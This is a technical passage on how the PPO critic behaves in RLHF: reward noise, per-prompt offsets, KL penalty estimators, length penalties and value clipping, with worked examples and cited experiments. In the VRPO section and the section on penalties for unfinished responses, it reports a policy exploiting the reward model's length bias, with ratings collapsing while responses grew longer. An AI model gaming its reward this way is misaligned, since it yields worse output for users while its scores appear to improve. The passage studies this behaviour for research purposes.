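Some systems take the score from a language model that samples a written judgement, or directly from a human rater. Scoring the same response twice can then give two different numbers. If this noise averages zero, has variance τ² and is independent for every score, then

Var(G | s) = Var(r̄ | s) + τ²

where r̄ is the average score that a response would get over many judgements. The first term tends to shrink towards the end of a response, but the second doesn't, because even the finished text doesn't determine what the judge will say.

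Averaging m independent judgements of each response reduces the extra variance to τ²/m. If r̄ has a variance of 1 and τ² is 0.5, going from one judgement to four lowers the total variance from 1.5 to 1.125. Most of the remaining variance comes from the policy's sampling, and only more responses can average it out.

Raters can also differ in how strict they are. In *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025), four annotators scored the same 1,110 dialogues as a check on the paper's evaluation method, and their averages ranged from 4.33 to 4.69 out of 5. If each response went to one of these annotators at random, the differences in strictness would add only about 0.018 to the variance of the scores. If one annotator scored a whole batch, that annotator's strictness would shift every target in it the same way. The averages don't show how much the annotators disagreed about individual dialogues, which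 could matter far more.

### Scores for different prompts are not comparable

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. As Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out, adding a number δ(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves every difference unchanged, and so leaves the training loss unchanged too. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether a typical answer to one prompt should score 2 or 7. An example in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation shows summaries of two different Reddit posts with scores of 3.92 and 6.84. The loss gives no reason to think that the second summary is better.

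This also helps explain another result from Shen and colleagues. When they compared the scores of one answer under two different instructions, the reward models favoured the correct instruction only 49.4% of the time. The gap between the two scores includes the difference between two offsets that training never fixed, so this poor result doesn't necessarily mean that the models scored the answer itself badly.

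The critic has to learn the reward model's per-prompt offsets because they are part of its target. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, and scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is 4 + 1 = 5, so a critic that predicts only each prompt's average score has an explained variance of 4/5, or 80%, even though it can't tell a promising response from a poor one to the same prompt. A critic that also predicted half of the variance within prompts would reach only 90%. If there are several responses per prompt, subtracting each prompt's average before computing explained variance would give 0% for the first critic and 50% for the second, which better reflects how well each distinguishes between responses to the same prompt.

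At λ = 1, an offset that the critic hasn't learned only adds noise to the policy update, like any other baseline error. In the example, the mean squared advantage at the prompt is 5 if the critic has learned none of the offsets, 1.4 if it has learned 90% of their variance, and 1 if it has learned them all. At lower λ, an unlearned positive offset has the same effect as a critic whose values are too low everywhere, which is to reward ending the response early on that prompt, while an unlearned negative offset rewards continuing.

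### Comparing two responses instead of predicting a score

Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, has no critic. It samples two responses to each prompt and uses only the difference between their scores. For fresh responses, before clipping, the gradient is

∇J = ½ E[(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) ∇log(π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x))]

Suppose the scores are 7.5 and 6.5. The update makes the first response more likely relative to the second, with a weight of 1. If an offset adds 20 to both scores, the weight is still 1.

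Wu and colleagues prove that PPO can produce different policy updates from two reward models that differ only in their offsets, even with the same initial critic and the same batch. But at λ = 1, the first updates on fresh responses still agree on average, so in practice the offsets mainly add noise while the critic learns them.

P3O also adds noise, because the second response's score is an imprecise baseline for the first. If scores for responses to the same prompt have a variance of 1, the squared difference between two of them averages 2. With a critic whose prediction for the prompt is off by e, the mean squared advantage is 1 + e², so pairing is less noisy only when e² is above 1. In the earlier example, pairing would be less noisy than a critic that had learned none of the offsets (mean squared advantage of 5) but noisier than one that had learned 90% of their variance (1.4).

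The experiments used learned preference rewards and models of up to 6 billion parameters. On assistant dialogues, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57.0% of the time. On Reddit summaries, P3O reached almost the same top reward as PPO while staying closer to the reference policy. We can't tell from these results how much the offsets hurt PPO, because P3O also treats a whole response as one action and clips its updates differently. A cleaner test would add artificial offsets to a reward model and measure how much worse PPO became.

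### Penalties for unfinished responses

Engineers sometimes adjust the reward model's score with a hand-written rule. Hugging Face recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any response that doesn't end with an end-of-text token, and its example commands subtract 1.0. The critic can learn this rule. If a fraction u of the policy's responses from some state are unfinished, a penalty of c lowers the value of that state by cu. If finished and unfinished responses have the same average score before the penalty, the penalty also adds c²u(1 − u) to the variance of the return.

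With a penalty of c = 1 and a fraction u = 0.5 of responses unfinished, the value falls by 0.5 and the variance rises by 0.25. If the policy then learns to finish 95% of its responses, the value rises by 0.45 even if the reward model's own scores stay the same. The penalty therefore moves the target somewhat early in training, but most of this movement stops once the policy reliably finishes its responses.

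The penalty for unfinished responses has to exceed the amount by which the reward model overrates them. If the reward model overrates them by 1.5 because they are long, a penalty of 1 still leaves them 0.5 ahead, and PPO will favour running into the length limit. In Hugging Face's benchmark with a 1-billion-parameter model, an AI judge preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, versus 33.0% for the model before reinforcement learning. That run used the penalty throughout, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

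### Errors that change during training

A reward model learns from a limited set of responses. As PPO changes the policy, the policy's responses may become less like those in that set, and the reward model's errors may grow. These errors will tend to be overestimates, because PPO reinforces whatever scores highly. The critic's target then rises without a matching rise in response quality.

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) observed this in *VRPO* when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to handle phone calls for a user. The reward model had learned from 36,000 labelled examples, and GPT-4o judged the resulting dialogues. PPO improved the average rating from 85.87% to 88.17% in the first 50 steps, but by the end of training the rating had fallen to 40.13%. Responses also grew much longer, and the researchers concluded that the policy was exploiting a preference for length in the reward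 model.

GRPO ended even lower, at 36.17%. It has no critic, and subtracting the group average cancels per-prompt offsets, so neither a bad critic nor offsets can explain its collapse. In the PPO run, a critic could have predicted the reward perfectly while the dialogues got worse.

Engineers can collect comparisons of the policy's newer responses and retrain the reward model. This may correct some of its errors, but it changes the critic's target everywhere at once. Even if the new model ranks every pair of responses as the old one did, its offsets may differ. If the old and new offsets are independent and each have a standard deviation of 2, their differences have a variance of 8. In the earlier example, the mean squared advantage at the prompt would then jump from 1 to 9 for a critic that was perfect under the old model. The jump should be smaller if the new reward model starts from the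 old one's weights, since it will probably keep many of the same offsets.

A sensible precaution is to rescore recent responses with the new reward model and train the critic on those scores before updating the policy again. This works like the warm-up at the start of training, but needs no new responses if the engineer has kept the recent ones.

### Can a better critic filter out the errors?

With enough data, a critic can average out independent judge noise in its predictions and learn the per-prompt offsets. It can also average out jumps in score between similar responses, as long as the policy keeps varying its wording. It can't average out an error that is fixed or that grows as the policy changes, because such an error shifts the expected score the critic is learning to predict.

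At λ = 1, no critic can remove the reward model's errors from the policy's expected update, because the errors remain in the return. If the reward model wrongly favours lists, even a critic that assigns no extra value to lists leaves the average update towards them unchanged.

At a lower λ, the critic's predictions largely determine the advantages of early tokens. A critic that had learned to predict quality but not the reward model's error could then protect the policy from that error. But the critic's training targets contain the error, so something other than the scores has to make the critic less likely to learn it.

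VRPO is designed to do this in two ways. It passes the critic's hidden state through a compressed, noisy code and penalises the information that code carries, so the critic should drop details that barely help to predict the return. It also attaches a frozen language-model output layer to the critic and adds losses on the tokens where this layer is most uncertain, which should keep the critic's representation tied to the meaning of the text. However, compression alone can't distinguish an error from a real pattern. A strong preference for length is simple and predicts the score well, so it would probably survive.

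The table shows the average dialogue rating during training, which started at 85.87%. One PPO run applied the same techniques to the reward model instead of the critic.

| Method | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 88.17 | 81.40 | 48.07 | 40.13 |
| PPO with modified reward model | 85.47 | 81.00 | 49.77 | 47.67 |
| GRPO | 83.63 | 48.10 | 36.27 | 36.17 |
| VRPO | 88.13 | 88.07 | 83.77 | 83.80 |

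VRPO avoided the collapse and kept response length almost constant, but its final score was lower than its starting score, and its best score was no higher than PPO's at step 50. Its critic may have filtered out the reward model's bias toward longer responses, or its policy may have changed more slowly. Comparing the methods at equal distances from the reference policy would help distinguish these explanations.

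DVPO, from the same research group, has the critic predict a distribution of returns. Three output heads each predict 200 quantiles, where the 0.1 quantile, for example, is the return that 10% of outcomes fall below. The critic averages the heads. Extra loss terms penalize the distribution if its low end is too wide or its high end is too narrow. Zhu and colleagues intend this to dampen misleading low scores without losing evidence of very good responses. The method seems less suited to the errors that PPO exploits, which make responses look better than they are.

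DVPO applies GAE to each quantile of the critic's predicted distribution and then averages the results. Since GAE only adds and subtracts multiples of its inputs, this gives the same advantage as ordinary GAE applied to the average of the quantiles. Predicting a distribution can therefore help the policy only by changing the critic's average prediction.

Zhu and colleagues compare DVPO with a more cautious critic that uses the lowest prediction from several heads. They argue that taking the minimum stabilizes training because it ignores unusually high predictions, but that it is too pessimistic because it discards real evidence of good outcomes. A small calculation supports the second point. If three heads have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, their minimum is 0.085 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 0.075. Their mean has no bias and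 a standard deviation of 0.058. With bootstrapped targets, the minimum's bias accumulates because each low estimate feeds into the targets for earlier tokens. Neither the minimum nor the mean removes errors in the reward model's scores, because all the heads learn from those same scores.

Most of DVPO's tests used mathematics and science questions and took the majority vote of five model answers as the label. A wrong label stays wrong throughout training, so this "noise" is a fixed error too. The table gives average accuracy across seven benchmarks. Before reinforcement learning, it was 34.64%.

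| Method | Trained on science | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 37.34 | 34.72 |
| Minimum over heads | 36.23 | 35.98 |
| DVPO | 39.63 | 39.70 |

Taking the minimum did worse than PPO after training on science but better after training on mathematics, which only partly supports the claim that the minimum is too pessimistic. In the science experiment, predicting quantiles without the extra loss terms scored 36.63%, also below PPO. DVPO's gain therefore seems to depend on how those terms shape the distribution.

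Only the dialogue experiment used a learned reward model. There, DVPO's average rating was 86.79%, compared with 86.26% before reinforcement learning and 85.20% for PPO. Zhu and colleagues stopped training early because some methods deteriorate badly later in training, so this comparison doesn't test whether DVPO would prevent the kind of collapse that occurred with PPO in the longer VRPO experiment.

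## How does the KL penalty change what the critic must predict?

In the original design of RLHF, the critic's target includes the KL penalty applied at each token. The critic therefore has to predict both how well the response will score and how far the rest of it will depart from the reference policy.

### A charge at every token

Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) from the score of each response y. The penalty was meant to keep the policy's text varied, to keep it within the range where the reward model was valid and, in the style tasks, to keep it coherent and on topic. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one log-ratio per token:

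ℓₜ = log(π(aₜ | sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ | sₜ))

Each token earns −βℓₜ, and the last one also earns the score. With γ = 1, the return from token t of a response with T tokens is

Gₜ = r(x, y) − β(ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T)

Suppose β is 0.1, a four-token response scores 1, and its log-ratios are 0.5, −0.2, 1.0 and 0.3. The Monte Carlo targets are then 0.84, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.97. Without the penalty, they would all be 1. The second token's KL term adds 0.02 to the return because the policy assigns that token a lower probability than the reference policy does.

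Averaged over the tokens the policy might choose in a state, ℓ is the KL divergence between the two policies there, which is never negative. The value is therefore

V(sₜ) = E[r(x, y) | sₜ] − β × (expected KL over the tokens still to come)

The critic must predict the expected score minus the KL penalties on tokens still to be written, leaving out those on tokens already written. Two partial responses with the same expected score can therefore have different values if one has 500 tokens left and the other has 50.

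The penalty also makes the reward depend on the policy, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) accordingly writes it as a function of the policy's weights. The earlier formula for how a value changes between an old policy π and a new policy π′ assumed a fixed reward. With the penalty it gains a term:

V^π′(s) = V^π(s) + E_π′[Σₜ A^π(sₜ, aₜ)] − β × (expected KL from π′ to π over the tokens still to come)

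In the earlier example, raising one token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the value by 0.08. If the old policy is also the reference policy and β is 0.05, the new term subtracts only 0.001. This term stays small as long as each update changes the policy only a little. Most of the drift in the value still comes from the advantages, which now include the KL penalties.

### How large are the shift and the noise?

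ℓ is measured in nats, and a token with ℓ = 1 nat is about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy. If β = 0.05 and the KL over a whole response is 5 nats, the value at the first token is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 below the expected score. If the KL builds up evenly, this gap is 0.125 halfway through the response and almost zero at the last token.

The total KL penalty also varies from one response to the next. Let L be the sum of a response's log-ratios. Since the reference policy's probabilities add up to one, E_π[exp(−L)] = 1. If L is roughly normal with mean m and variance v, this average is about exp(−m + v/2), so v ≈ 2m. Since m is the KL, the variance of L for nearby policies is about twice the KL, or 10 in the illustration. The penalty is 0.05 × L, so its standard deviation is 0.05 × √10, or about 0.16.

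If the KL penalties were independent of the score, they would add 0.025 to the variance of the return. That is 10% of the variance of a pass-or-fail reward at even odds, and 2.5% of the variance of a reward-model score with a variance of 1. But training makes high-scoring responses more probable, so those responses tend to have larger log-ratios and therefore larger penalties. The penalties then cancel part of the spread in the scores, or all of it if the policy is fully trained.

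### Where the value ends up

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Define a policy π* by

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this solution as the reference policy tilted toward high-reward responses. Taking logarithms gives r = β log Z + β log(π*/π_ref), and substituting this into the objective of any policy π gives

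E_π[r − β log(π/π_ref)] = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The last term is zero when π = π* and lowers the objective otherwise. So π* is the best policy, and its value is

V* = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)]

Here is a second illustration. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy and solves a pass-or-fail prompt 20% of the time, so the value is 0.20. With β = 0.1, the value at the optimum is

V* = 0.1 × log(0.8 + 0.2e¹⁰) ≈ 0.84

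The optimal policy almost always passes. Its KL is 1.61 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.16. The end point for the same prompt changes with β.

| β | Success rate at the optimum | KL (nats) | Charge | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

A weak penalty barely limits how far the target moves. At β = 0.1 the value still rises by 0.64, compared with 0.8 without a penalty. At β = 1 it rises by only 0.10, but the policy also learns much less.

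V* doesn't depend on the current policy, so it would give the critic a fixed target. But it would be a poor baseline early in training. Predicting 0.84 when the current policy's true value is 0.20 raises the mean squared advantage from 0.16 to 0.57. V* is also hard to estimate for difficult prompts, because the average is dominated by successes that the reference policy rarely produces.

The noise disappears under π* because the penalised return r − β log(π*/π_ref) equals β log Z for every response. In the last row of the table, the policy passes 40% of the time, so the reward alone has a variance of 0.24, but the penalised return is 0.30 whether the response passes or fails. Likewise, from any partial response, the remaining penalised return is the same for every completion. This is one reason to include the penalty in the critic's target, especially when β is large enough that scores still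 vary substantially. Actual training runs don't reach the optimum, so they get only part of the benefit.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes PPO's treatment of the KL constraint as ad hoc and proposes a method that learns action values, the expected return after each possible token. On summarisation and single-turn dialogue, the method optimised the penalised objective about as well as PPO, and language-model judges consistently preferred its responses. Designing the value function around the penalty can therefore work in RLHF, but the similar scores on the objective don't suggest that PPO's critic was limiting its performance.

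### When β changes during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore let a controller adjust β after each batch:

eₜ = clip((KLₜ − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ(1 + 0.1eₜ)

β rises when the policy has drifted too far and falls when it has stayed too close. Clipping limits each change to 2%, so β needs at least 35 batches to double.

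Every change in β rescales the KL part of the critic's target but not the score part. Some of the paper's runs had a KL target of 8 nats. Suppose the policy and its scores stay the same, with the KL at 10 nats, and the controller raises β from 0.05 to 0.1 because the KL is above the target. The expected total penalty at the first token grows from 0.5 to 1.0. The reward model's scores were scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's responses, so the value falls by half a standard deviation. The controller raises β in steps, and the first step lowers the value by 0.01. In the earlier lag calculation, a critic with α = 0.05 would lag behind a steady drift of that size by 0.2.

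Software libraries still include the controller, for example as PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports that in one PPO run with this controller and an initial β of 0.05, the reward began to fall partway through training because the policy had moved so far that the KL term dominated. Without KL control, PPO converged to a higher reward but a much larger KL.

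A critic in such a run can appear accurate just by tracking how many tokens remain. If the total KL penalty is 2 and builds up evenly over the response, the expected remaining penalty has a variance of 2²/12 = 0.33 across positions. If the score has a variance of 1, and ignoring noise in the penalties, a critic that knows only how much of the response remains has an explained variance of 0.33/1.33 = 25%.

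An engineer could give the critic two outputs, one for the expected score and one for the expected remaining KL, so that it need not relearn its target each time β changes. The training program would combine the outputs using the current β. A new β would then affect the two outputs' targets only by changing the policy.

Rescaling the scores has a similar effect to changing β. Zheng and colleagues normalise and clip the scores using their historical mean and variance before subtracting the penalty. If the historical standard deviation doubles, each raw score point counts for half as much relative to the penalty, which is equivalent to doubling β. Whitening the per-token rewards, by contrast, rescales the penalty too.

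### Which estimate of the KL to charge

The log-ratio ℓ is only one way to estimate the KL from a sampled token. Researchers call it k1 and compare it with two others:

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

Some programs also set negative values of k1 to zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes that this lowers the variance but biases the estimate. For example, if the reference policy gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and the trained policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the true KL is 0.0201, but the estimate averages 0.1094 when negative values are set to zero.

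| Estimate | At the likelier token | At the other token | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0201 | 0.039 |
| k1, negatives set to 0 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.1094 | 0.008 |
| k2 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.0199 | 0.00002 |
| k3 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.0201 | 0.00003 |

Setting negative penalties to zero makes the average penalty more than five times too large, and the critic would learn to predict this inflated average. For the critic's regression alone, k3 looks ideal because it leaves the correct value unchanged and removes almost all of the noise that k1 adds.

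k3 is a bad penalty for training the policy. It penalizes the more likely token less than the other one (0.016 against 0.027), so the update raises that token's probability further, away from the reference policy. k1 penalizes the more likely token more, so the update moves the policy back toward the reference. They differ because the policy gradient treats the reward as a constant, although the penalty depends on the policy. The term this leaves out is zero for k1, where it is the average of ∇log π, but not for k3.

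Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, saw this failure when they trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems using verifiable rewards and no critic. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at all four values of β they tested, from 0.05 to 1, but with k1 in the reward it was stable. The argument about the gradient doesn't involve the task reward, so it applies to RLHF as well.

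### Charging the policy through its loss instead

GRPO popularised a different approach, which adds the KL estimate to the policy's loss and differentiates it directly. PPO can do the same, and the critic then has to predict only the score. Every token of a response again has the same label at λ = 1, and changing β moves the target only by changing the policy.

The choice of estimate matters here too, but in a different way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, work out the number that each loss puts in front of ∇log π:

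- k1 gives 1, so its average gradient is zero and it adds only noise.
- k2 gives ℓ, the same as charging k1 in the reward.
- k3 gives 1 − exp(−ℓ), which is close to ℓ only when the two policies nearly agree.

If the policy assigns a response ten times the probability that the reference policy does, k2 pushes that probability down with a strength of 2.3 and k3 with a strength of 0.9. If the policy assigns it a tenth of the reference probability, k2 pushes the probability up with a strength of 2.3 and k3 with a strength of 9. So k3 corrects the policy weakly when a response's probability is well above the reference and strongly when it is well below.

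In their own GRPO runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and β = 0.5, adding k1 to the loss made almost no difference. Both k2 and k3 restrained the policy, but k2 kept it closer to the reference policy than k3 did, with less variable rewards. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, k1 in the loss made several runs unstable, perhaps because of the extra noise.

They also compared the two stable arrangements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, at β = 0.05, averaging evaluations over three seeds. With the Qwen model, k1 in the reward scored a relative 6% higher than k3 in the loss on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. With the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. The arrangements differ in both the estimate and its placement, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward is the better place for the penalty.

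Both arrangements also helped in highly asynchronous training, where some runs without a penalty were unstable. However, the simple equivalences no longer hold when the responses come from an older version of the policy. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO's ratio ρ, which corrects for the change in the policy, automatically applies to a penalty in the reward, but programs usually leave it out for a penalty in the loss. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each form of the penalty needs in this case.

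Many recent experiments with critics, including those of Zhou et al., Yuan et al., Hu et al. and Li et al., leave the KL penalty out of the critic's target. Their findings about noise weighting, λ and flat predictions therefore come from a simpler regression than the one in the original RLHF systems. Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when a program checks the answers, because the policy has fewer errors to exploit than with a learned reward model.

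A compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference policy to the current one, as ProRL does. Liu and colleagues report that ProRL uses k2 in the loss. If its penalty were in the reward, each reset would set all the log-ratios to zero and raise the value at the prompt by 0.25 in the first illustration, and a critic would need time to learn the new values.

### What the policy loses when the critic doesn't see the penalty

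A token can lead to later text where the policy diverges far from the reference policy. Suppose one opening leads to 100 tokens with a KL of 0.05 nats each, and another to 100 tokens with a KL of 0.01 nats each, for totals of 5 nats and 1 nat. With β = 0.05 in the reward, the penalty lowers the first opening's expected return by 0.25 and the second's by 0.05. This difference of 0.2 pushes the policy toward the second opening.

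If the program adds a penalty for each token to the loss, each token is penalized only for its own log-ratio, and the gradient ignores how the choice of opening affects later penalties. According to a summary of Tang and Munos's *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), this common implementation computes only part of the gradient of the full KL. Liu and colleagues' equivalence between k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward doesn't remove the problem, because their derivation treats the whole response as one action. Squaring the sum of the log-ratios would keep the effect on later tokens, but summing the squares of the individual log-ratios does not.

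A third option is to include the KL penalty in the policy's reward but train the critic to predict only the score. At λ = 1, omitting the penalty from the critic's target only adds error to the baseline, so the gradient stays correct on average. In the first illustration, the critic's prediction would be 0.25 too high at the first token, which would add 0.0625 to the mean squared advantage.

| Where the penalty enters | Critic's target at λ = 1 | Does a token pay for the KL it causes later? |
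|---|---|---|
| Reward, for both networks | Score minus remaining charges | Yes |
| Reward, for the policy only | Score | Yes at λ = 1, but only for nearby tokens at a lower λ |
| Policy's loss, token by token | Score | No |

The third option is much less attractive at a lower λ. GAE then gives distant KL penalties little weight, and a critic trained only on scores can't make up for that because it doesn't predict them. With λ = 0.95, the advantage estimate for the opening in the example would leave out about 80% of the KL penalty that the opening leads to.

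Whether the critic predicts the penalty therefore matters more when the policy relies on the critic's later predictions. None of the comparisons above tests this directly, because the experiments on where to put the penalty had no critic. A direct test would train PPO with the same reward model, KL estimate and β in all three arrangements, and compare the scores at equal KL.

### Length penalties pose the same choice

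*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) notes that many PPO-style recipes add a penalty for long responses to the reward. JustRL II (2026), a recipe for training small models on mathematics with responses of up to 128,000 tokens, shows why engineers want one. In a run without a critic, the MiniCPM RL Team saw the average response grow from about 30,000 tokens to as many as 50,000, while the share of responses that hit the limit rose from about 1% to between 6% and 8%. Their full recipe includes both a critic and what OpenBMB's *JustRL-II-base-model* calls "tail-only overlong control".

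The model page does not specify whether this control enters the critic's targets. According to the page, the critic's initial bias matches the average pass rate of the training problems, which suits a critic that predicts correctness alone. If the targets also included a length penalty, the pass rate would be too high a first guess.

Leaving a length penalty out of the critic's targets causes the same problems as leaving out the KL penalty. At a lower λ, the length penalty affects tokens near the end but has little effect on an early decision to start a long calculation. A critic trained with the penalty could lower its prediction as soon as that calculation began.

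In return, the critic still predicts the chance of a correct answer, which engineers can check against the pass rate of several responses to the same prompt. Engineers can also change the length penalty during a run without changing the critic's target.

A critic trained only on correctness still responds to length. *Unlocking the Critic* used a frozen critic's prediction at the end of a response as the reward for further training. Long responses were more often wrong, so the critic had learned to score them lower, and a policy trained on its raw scores stopped reasoning. To fix this, the paper estimated how the scores varied with length among responses of equal correctness and subtracted that variation before using the scores as rewards.

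## Does value clipping help?

One noisy outcome can move the critic's prediction a long way, especially when training reuses the same batch several times. Many PPO implementations try to limit this with value clipping, which is modeled on the clipping in PPO's policy objective. Once a prediction has moved a set distance towards its target, the loss stops moving it further until the next batch.

### How the clipped loss works

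Let V be the critic's current prediction at a state, V_old its prediction before the round's updates, and R the target. The program computes two squared errors, one for V and one for V held within ε of V_old, and uses the larger:

L = max[(V − R)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − R)²]

Suppose the old prediction is 0.4, the target is 1 and ε is 0.2, so the band runs from 0.2 to 0.6.

| Current prediction | Held within the band | Ordinary squared error | Clipped squared error | Effect of the gradient |
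|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Raises the prediction |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.16 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.64 | Raises the prediction |
| 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.16 | None |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.16 | Lowers the prediction |

Inside the band, the two errors are equal and training proceeds as usual. At 0.7 the clipped error is larger, and the gradient is zero because that error depends on the edge of the band, not on the exact prediction. At 0.1 the prediction has moved away from the target, so the ordinary error is larger and its full gradient moves the prediction back. The gradient vanishes only when the prediction has moved more than ε toward the target. Even then, a prediction that overshoots the target is corrected if its ordinary error exceeds the clipped one, as at 1.5 but not at 1.3.

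Predictions can still leave the band. One large gradient step can carry a prediction past the edge, and updates for other tokens can move it too, because all predictions share the same weights. Adam, the usual optimiser, updates the weights using a running average of recent gradients, so a prediction can also keep moving after its own gradient has dropped to zero. PPO's policy clipping has the same weakness. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot and found that the largest probability ratios consistently exceeded the limit of 1 + ε.

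Clipping can't affect the first gradient step on a batch, because V still equals V_old and the clipped and unclipped errors are the same. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, defaults to four passes over each batch with one gradient step per pass, so value clipping can affect only the last three steps. The library's quick-start command sets the number of passes to one, so clipping has no effect there. The PPO baselines in Zhou and colleagues' comparison with EasyPPO also took one optimiser step per batch, so the comparison can't show whether value clipping helps, whatever threshold the baselines used.

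### A threshold in units of reward

The clipping parameter ε limits a ratio of probabilities in the policy objective, so 0.2 means the same thing in every task. In the value loss, it limits how far the new value prediction can move from the old one, so the effect of 0.2 depends on the scale of the reward. OpenAI's PPO code nevertheless used the same number in both places, according to Engstrom and colleagues.

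Suppose the old prediction is 0, the target is 3 and ε is 0.2. If no batch moves the prediction past the edge of its band, the critic needs at least 15 batches to reach the target. If rewards were between 0 and 1, it could cross the whole range in five batches. Two summaries in Hugging Face's documentation scored 3.92 and 6.84. A critic that started from 0 would need 20 batches to reach the first score and 35 to reach the second.

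Whether clipping has any effect also depends on how fast the critic learns. Suppose the critic from the earlier lag calculation, which moves 5% of the way to its target at each step, makes four passes over a batch. With pass-or-fail rewards, the largest possible error is 1, so four passes move the prediction by at most 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185. This is below the clipping threshold of 0.2, so clipping never acts. If the target is instead 3 away, the prediction moves 0.29 in two passes, and clipping then cancels the other two. Without clipping, four passes would have moved it 0.56, so clipping roughly halves the critic's progress when its prediction is far from the target.

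A steadily improving policy is unlikely to cause this problem. In the lag calculation the true value rose by 0.005 per update, well within a clipping band of 0.2. Clipping matters more at the start of training, if nobody has warmed up the critic, and after a sudden change in the target. If engineers retrain the reward model and the score for a prompt shifts by 2.8, a clipped critic needs about 14 batches to catch up.

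Rescaling the rewards changes how large ε is relative to the returns. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's first RLHF code divided the per-token rewards in each mini-batch by their standard deviation. Suppose there are no KL penalties, scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each response has 24 tokens. Only one token in 24 has a reward, so the variance over all tokens is 1/24, and the division multiplies every score by √24, or about 4.9. An ε of 0.2 is then about 4% of the standard deviation of the returns instead of 20%. With 300-token responses, it would be about 1%. TRL leaves this rescaling off by default, so ε applies to whatever scale the reward model uses.

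The best ε depends on the scale of the rewards, unlike the best learning speed calculated earlier, so it makes more sense to set ε as a fraction of the standard deviation of the returns than to copy the policy's 0.2. TRL logs the fraction of value updates that clipping affects. If that fraction stays near zero, the choice of ε is irrelevant. If it is high for the first few dozen batches, ε is probably too small for the reward model's scores.

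### What clipping does to noisy targets

Slowing the critic down might still be worthwhile if it kept single outcomes from changing the predictions sharply. We can calculate how clipping affects noise in an idealised case with one state, from which the policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Each batch contains one outcome, and the critic fits it as closely as the clipping allows.

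Without clipping, the critic predicts the last outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Its predictions average 0.3, the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.46. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the prediction moves up by 0.2 after a success and down by 0.2 after a failure, stopping at 0 and 1, so it follows a random walk on six values. In the long run, upward and downward moves between neighbouring values must balance, so each value is 0.3/0.7 times as common as the one below it. The average prediction is then about 0.14, less than half the true value.

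| ε | Average prediction | Standard deviation | Total error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 (no effect) | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Clipping thus reduces variance but adds bias. Squared error finds the mean by moving a prediction more when it is further from the outcome. When the prediction is 0.2, a success should move it four times as far as a failure, which makes up for successes being rarer. Clipping makes both moves the same size, so the prediction drifts towards the median, which is 0 here because failures are more common. For a success probability of 0.7, the average prediction would be 0.86. Such a critic predicts almost certain failure on hard prompts and almost certain success on easy ones.

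Clipping can still help. At λ = 1, the critic's error only adds noise to the policy update, so the total error is what matters. In this example, the mean squared advantage would be 0.21 with an accurate critic, about a third higher with the clipped critic, and twice as high with the critic that copies the last outcome.

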